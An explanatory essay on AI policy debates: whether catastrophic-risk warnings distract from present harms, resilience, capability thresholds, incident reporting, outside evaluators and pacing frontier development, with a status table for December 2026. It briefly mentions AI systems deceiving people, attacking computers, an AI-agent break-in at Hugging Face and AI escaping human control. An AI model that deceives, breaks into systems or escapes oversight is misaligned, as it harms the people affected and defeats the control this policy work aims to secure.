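AI is already harming people. Police forces use facial recognition to track people, criminals clone voices to commit fraud, and employers screen applicants with software that may discriminate against them. Some critics argue that warnings about an AI catastrophe take attention and money away from these problems. If they are right, preparing for dangerous AI leaves less of both for present harms, however far away the danger is.

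### The distraction objection

AlgorithmWatch is a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to a common way of weighing them. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by everyone who might ever live gives a result that outweighs any present concern, including human rights. But the 1% comes from asking experts about something that has never happened, so it isn't an observed frequency like the share of coin tosses that land heads.

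They also think people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking which AI systems society wants. They suspect this suits AI companies, because a disaster that may never happen costs them nothing today. As evidence of influence, they cite the $336 million Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

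*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, responds to a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers can't study every risk at once. An asteroid could also wipe us out, yet we spend little on preventing that because other problems are more pressing. Rules written for a future superintelligence may also work badly for present problems. For example, restricting the release of open models might stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent.

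Richards and colleagues still support some research on extreme risks, such as ways to detect manipulation by AI, because it is useful now. They expect plenty of warning before extinction becomes a realistic threat. AI depends on people to run mines, factories and power stations, and each step towards automating them would give people a chance to intervene. This argument is reasonable for AI that no longer depends on people, but it is less reassuring about misuse, which doesn't require that automation.

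AlgorithmWatch has a point about the probabilities, since a change of wording moved AI researchers' forecasts by 56 years. But the case for preparing does not depend on future generations. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of the people now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, roughly as many as tobacco causes in a year. Someone who rejects the 1% still has to decide how much to prepare, and refusing to name a probability doesn't make that decision easier. The claim that catastrophe is a convenient subject for companies is also less convincing now that some proposals would let regulators stop them from training their most valuable models.

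### Testing whether people get distracted

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the objection in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, and then answered questions about their concerns. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms.

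With that many participants, even a fairly small average drop would probably have shown up. The researchers do not seem to have been hoping for this answer. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes calling the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

However, a legislature has to divide its debating time between bills, even though a person can worry about two things at once. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from following years of news coverage. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" detract from discussing present ones.

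The objection about budgets depends on what donors and officials would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy's other causes included global health and farm animal welfare, so much of its $336 million would probably not have gone to research on biased algorithms. It is harder to rule out that senators would otherwise have spent their time on present harms.

Political bargaining shows more clearly how the two causes can conflict. AI companies have wanted federal law to override state laws on AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries mostly about catastrophe and opposes this for the most advanced models, but he is open to it in areas such as deepfakes, content labelling and child safety. A deal on those terms might trade some existing protections for protection from a later danger. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls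 for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. This would avoid much of the conflict.

People who fear catastrophe may also need the public's concern about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. When it tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised more concern. Concern in a survey falls far short of political action, but the result suggests that campaigners against catastrophe would be unwise to dismiss these issues.

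### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

In a 2018 paper, the risk researcher Seth Baum divided AI experts into "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their dispute was a poor use of attention. He thought a more important division was between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could both belong to the second group, work together to enlarge it, and support research and policies that make any AI more beneficial. Baum advised them to emphasise near-term AI because officials and most AI researchers were more interested in it.

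Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) found that the two labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects appear, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The answers can vary independently, as these examples of our own show.

| Problem | AI it requires | When its effects appear | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now, and throughout people's careers | Well documented | Serious for those affected |
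| Criminals using AI to shut down a power grid | Today's or slightly better | Immediately | Uncertain | Possibly extreme |
| Widespread job loss | Better than today's | Over years or decades | Disputed | Very large |
| AI that escapes human control | Much better at long tasks and at deception | Unknown | Speculative | Possibly extreme |

The label "near-term" would group the first two problems together, although they need different remedies. The second has more in common with the fourth, because better security would help against both. The labels also hide changes in the evidence. In 2020 a break-in by AI agents was a speculative future risk, but one has since happened, in the attack on Hugging Face.

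Baum's proposal works best when one policy serves both groups. It gives less guidance to a government choosing between hiring a hacking expert and an investigator of discrimination.

### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against drastic limits on AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity and the internet did, which would give governments time to respond to problems as they appear. They therefore recommend building resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them.

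They would put many defences outside the AI model. A model that drafts an email often can't tell whether the sender is a colleague or a fraudster. The email provider has more information and can block the message whichever model wrote it. They also want governments to fund defensive tools, require more transparency, protect whistleblowers and collect better evidence about how people use and misuse AI.

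Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that these get harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build, and that a single failure can do more damage if everyone depends on a handful of companies. They also reject compromises between their view and that of people who fear superintelligence. A restriction that would help if one view is right may do harm if the other is, so a compromise is not necessarily safe.

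People who fear superintelligence also have reason to want resilience, since it helps protect even against AI developed in secret. But hospitals and banks need years to replace old software and encryption, and may not finish before much better hacking tools arrive.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that AI can speed up AI research before it spreads through the economy. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast supports this reply, while the modest effects on employment so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Both sides could be right, the first about AI research and the second about the wider economy.

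In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also supported transparency, auditing and better government monitoring of AI. They still disagree, mostly about whether such AI will arrive soon and whether governments should restrict development before it does.

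### Policies that make sense on any date

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their co-authors look for policies that would be worthwhile even if their view of the danger is wrong. They require each measure to have low costs or clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. Each must also target only the development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the use of existing AI, putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

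Incident reporting meets these requirements fairly easily. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such reports can help researchers and also victims, who don't always notice a break-in themselves. A register of incidents would also show which kinds of failure are becoming more common, and it is hard to reconstruct well years later.

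Better security for AI models is also worthwhile, however soon dangerous AI arrives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may be stealing American companies' models, which would give it more access to them than the US government has. Criminals could use a stolen model for fraud this year, so preventing theft is useful even if AI never becomes capable of anything worse.

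Outside audits would not necessarily catch present harms. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to undergo tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Auditors who cover only these areas will not look for discrimination in hiring or political surveillance. The proposal would also apply only to very large developers, whereas a small company can sell a biased product built on someone else's model.

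AlgorithmWatch's alternative partly fills the gap. Loi and colleagues are developing assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, with input from the people affected. They have also studied chatbots' safeguards during elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they did not reliably recognise regional candidates. Both kinds of audit need access to systems, honest reporting and protection for employees who speak up. A law could provide these for both, but the auditors would still need different skills and separate budgets.

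### Thresholds instead of dates

To set a capability threshold, a company or government names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and decides in advance what safeguards a model with that ability needs. Someone who expects the ability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both support this policy, because most of the burden comes only when a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September, is an example.

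Holden Karnofsky, who doubted in 2011 that early safety work was useful, later defended rules of this kind. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he thought that understanding AI's risks properly could easily take decades of research. Premature regulation might be badly designed, but waiting could mean accepting a great deal of risk. He suggested that companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products.

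A company can weaken its own commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, includes the change in a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered Calvin with examples of decisions that had cost Anthropic money or slowed it down, such as delaying Mythos.

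Anthropic had a serious reason to change the policy, because a cautious company that stops alone may let a less cautious one take the lead. But Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause would seldom hold. Anthropic still has thresholds, but outsiders can no longer assume that it will stop if it crosses one without adequate safeguards.

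A threshold can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested using its perplexity scores to help pace AI development. Those scores did not reflect most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit based on them could have missed it too.

Computing power is easier to measure than ability. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that any rule based on a model's features may soon be out of date, because an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would instead regulate large developers as businesses, much as governments regulate banks and insurers.

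Anthropic's June proposal combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about two years a developer could match a model at the 10²⁵ limit with a tenth of the computing power. Anthropic suggests reviewing the limits annually and eventually replacing the computing limit with tests of what models can do. Even so, a developer below both financial limits would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

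The hardest problem is lead time. If a company needs two years to build adequate security and its models' time horizon doubles every four months, it has to start when the horizon is only 1/64 of the dangerous level. A threshold set at the dangerous level is useful for deciding when to stop, but preparation has to begin so much earlier that the company still needs a rough idea of when its models will reach that level.

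### Slowing the frontier

Pacing means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. It is the policy that loses the most value if the danger is far off. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have something relevant to study. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

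His September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic countries and their AI companies agree on standards and limits, and that they then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company had agreed to let others watch, which is different from slowing down.

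The second essay, which Amodei (2026) called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that he wants legislation to follow:

- Companies assess the risks before they release a model, and also when they begin training one or using it internally.
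- Government agencies or approved outsiders test models, and the authorities can block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- After a large advance in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. A regulator can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop training or use of a model that lacks the safeguards its abilities call for.

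Anthropic has also acted on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

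The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step, and they do give researchers a chance to examine a new model before relying on it.

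A limit on self-improvement is also hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Outsiders likewise cannot see what a data centre is training. Evaluators inside a company could at least ask staff what they are using a new model for and check the records.

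Two other critics, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, want much more than pacing and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Fist and colleagues are more hesitant about pacing than Amodei and aren't sure its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If pacing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation of research and give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. They want governments to prepare now because this approach can't be improvised.

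### What had changed by December 2026

Most of what the proposals describe is still voluntary.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Six METR staff at Anthropic; OpenAI has announced some form of access |
| White House accord on independent evaluation | Six companies have signed, but it is not binding |
| Delay before training the next model | At least six weeks at Anthropic |
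| Wait before using a new model to improve the next | 14 days at Anthropic, as an experiment |
| US government review before release | 30 days under an executive order |
| Federal law with power to block dangerous models | Proposed |
| Agreement with China on the pace of development | None, though there is to be a hotline for incidents |

The access given to outside evaluators is the most substantial change. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

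However, the companies still choose who evaluates them. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's permission to publish. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would achieve much at a company determined to write them badly.

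In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The government cannot enforce the accord. A draft of the June executive order provided for a 90-day review, but Trump cut it to 30 days after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

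State laws go further on transparency. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

A strong federal law remains unlikely in the near future because Trump opposes binding rules, though Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow development. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reporting might win enough votes to override a veto.

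### Acting too early or too late

| Policy | If it proves too early | If it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and audits | Some paperwork and staff costs, with benefits against present harms | Officials have to act with little evidence |
| Security | Higher costs and less convenient research, but fewer thefts | Thieves keep what they have already copied |
| Capability thresholds | Mostly the cost of testing | Companies reach the threshold without adequate safeguards |
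| Pacing | Delayed benefits, and rivals may gain ground | Safety research runs out of time |

The delayed benefits could be very large. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure came, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each month's delay would lead to 500,000 more deaths. If dangerous AI could kill a tenth of the people alive, a month's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the probability of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,600.

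That seems achievable when researchers have dangerous models to study and are making progress on controlling them. It is much less plausible if the danger is 20 years away and nobody knows what the models will look like. Someone who expects slow progress should probably also expect fewer cures in the next few years. An early delay would then do less harm than this calculation implies, but there would still be little reason to accept it.

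Governments can limit the downsides of acting early by making a law expire unless they renew it. The expiry date is an imperfect safeguard, because companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Even if lobbying keeps a bad law in place, repealing it is still easier than reversing a catastrophe.

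Waiting can also lead to bad laws. Fist and colleagues fear that a public backlash against AI could push governments into poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. People who oppose heavy regulation therefore have their own reason to want incident reports, trained auditors and carefully drafted rules in place before an emergency, even if they think dangerous AI is decades away.
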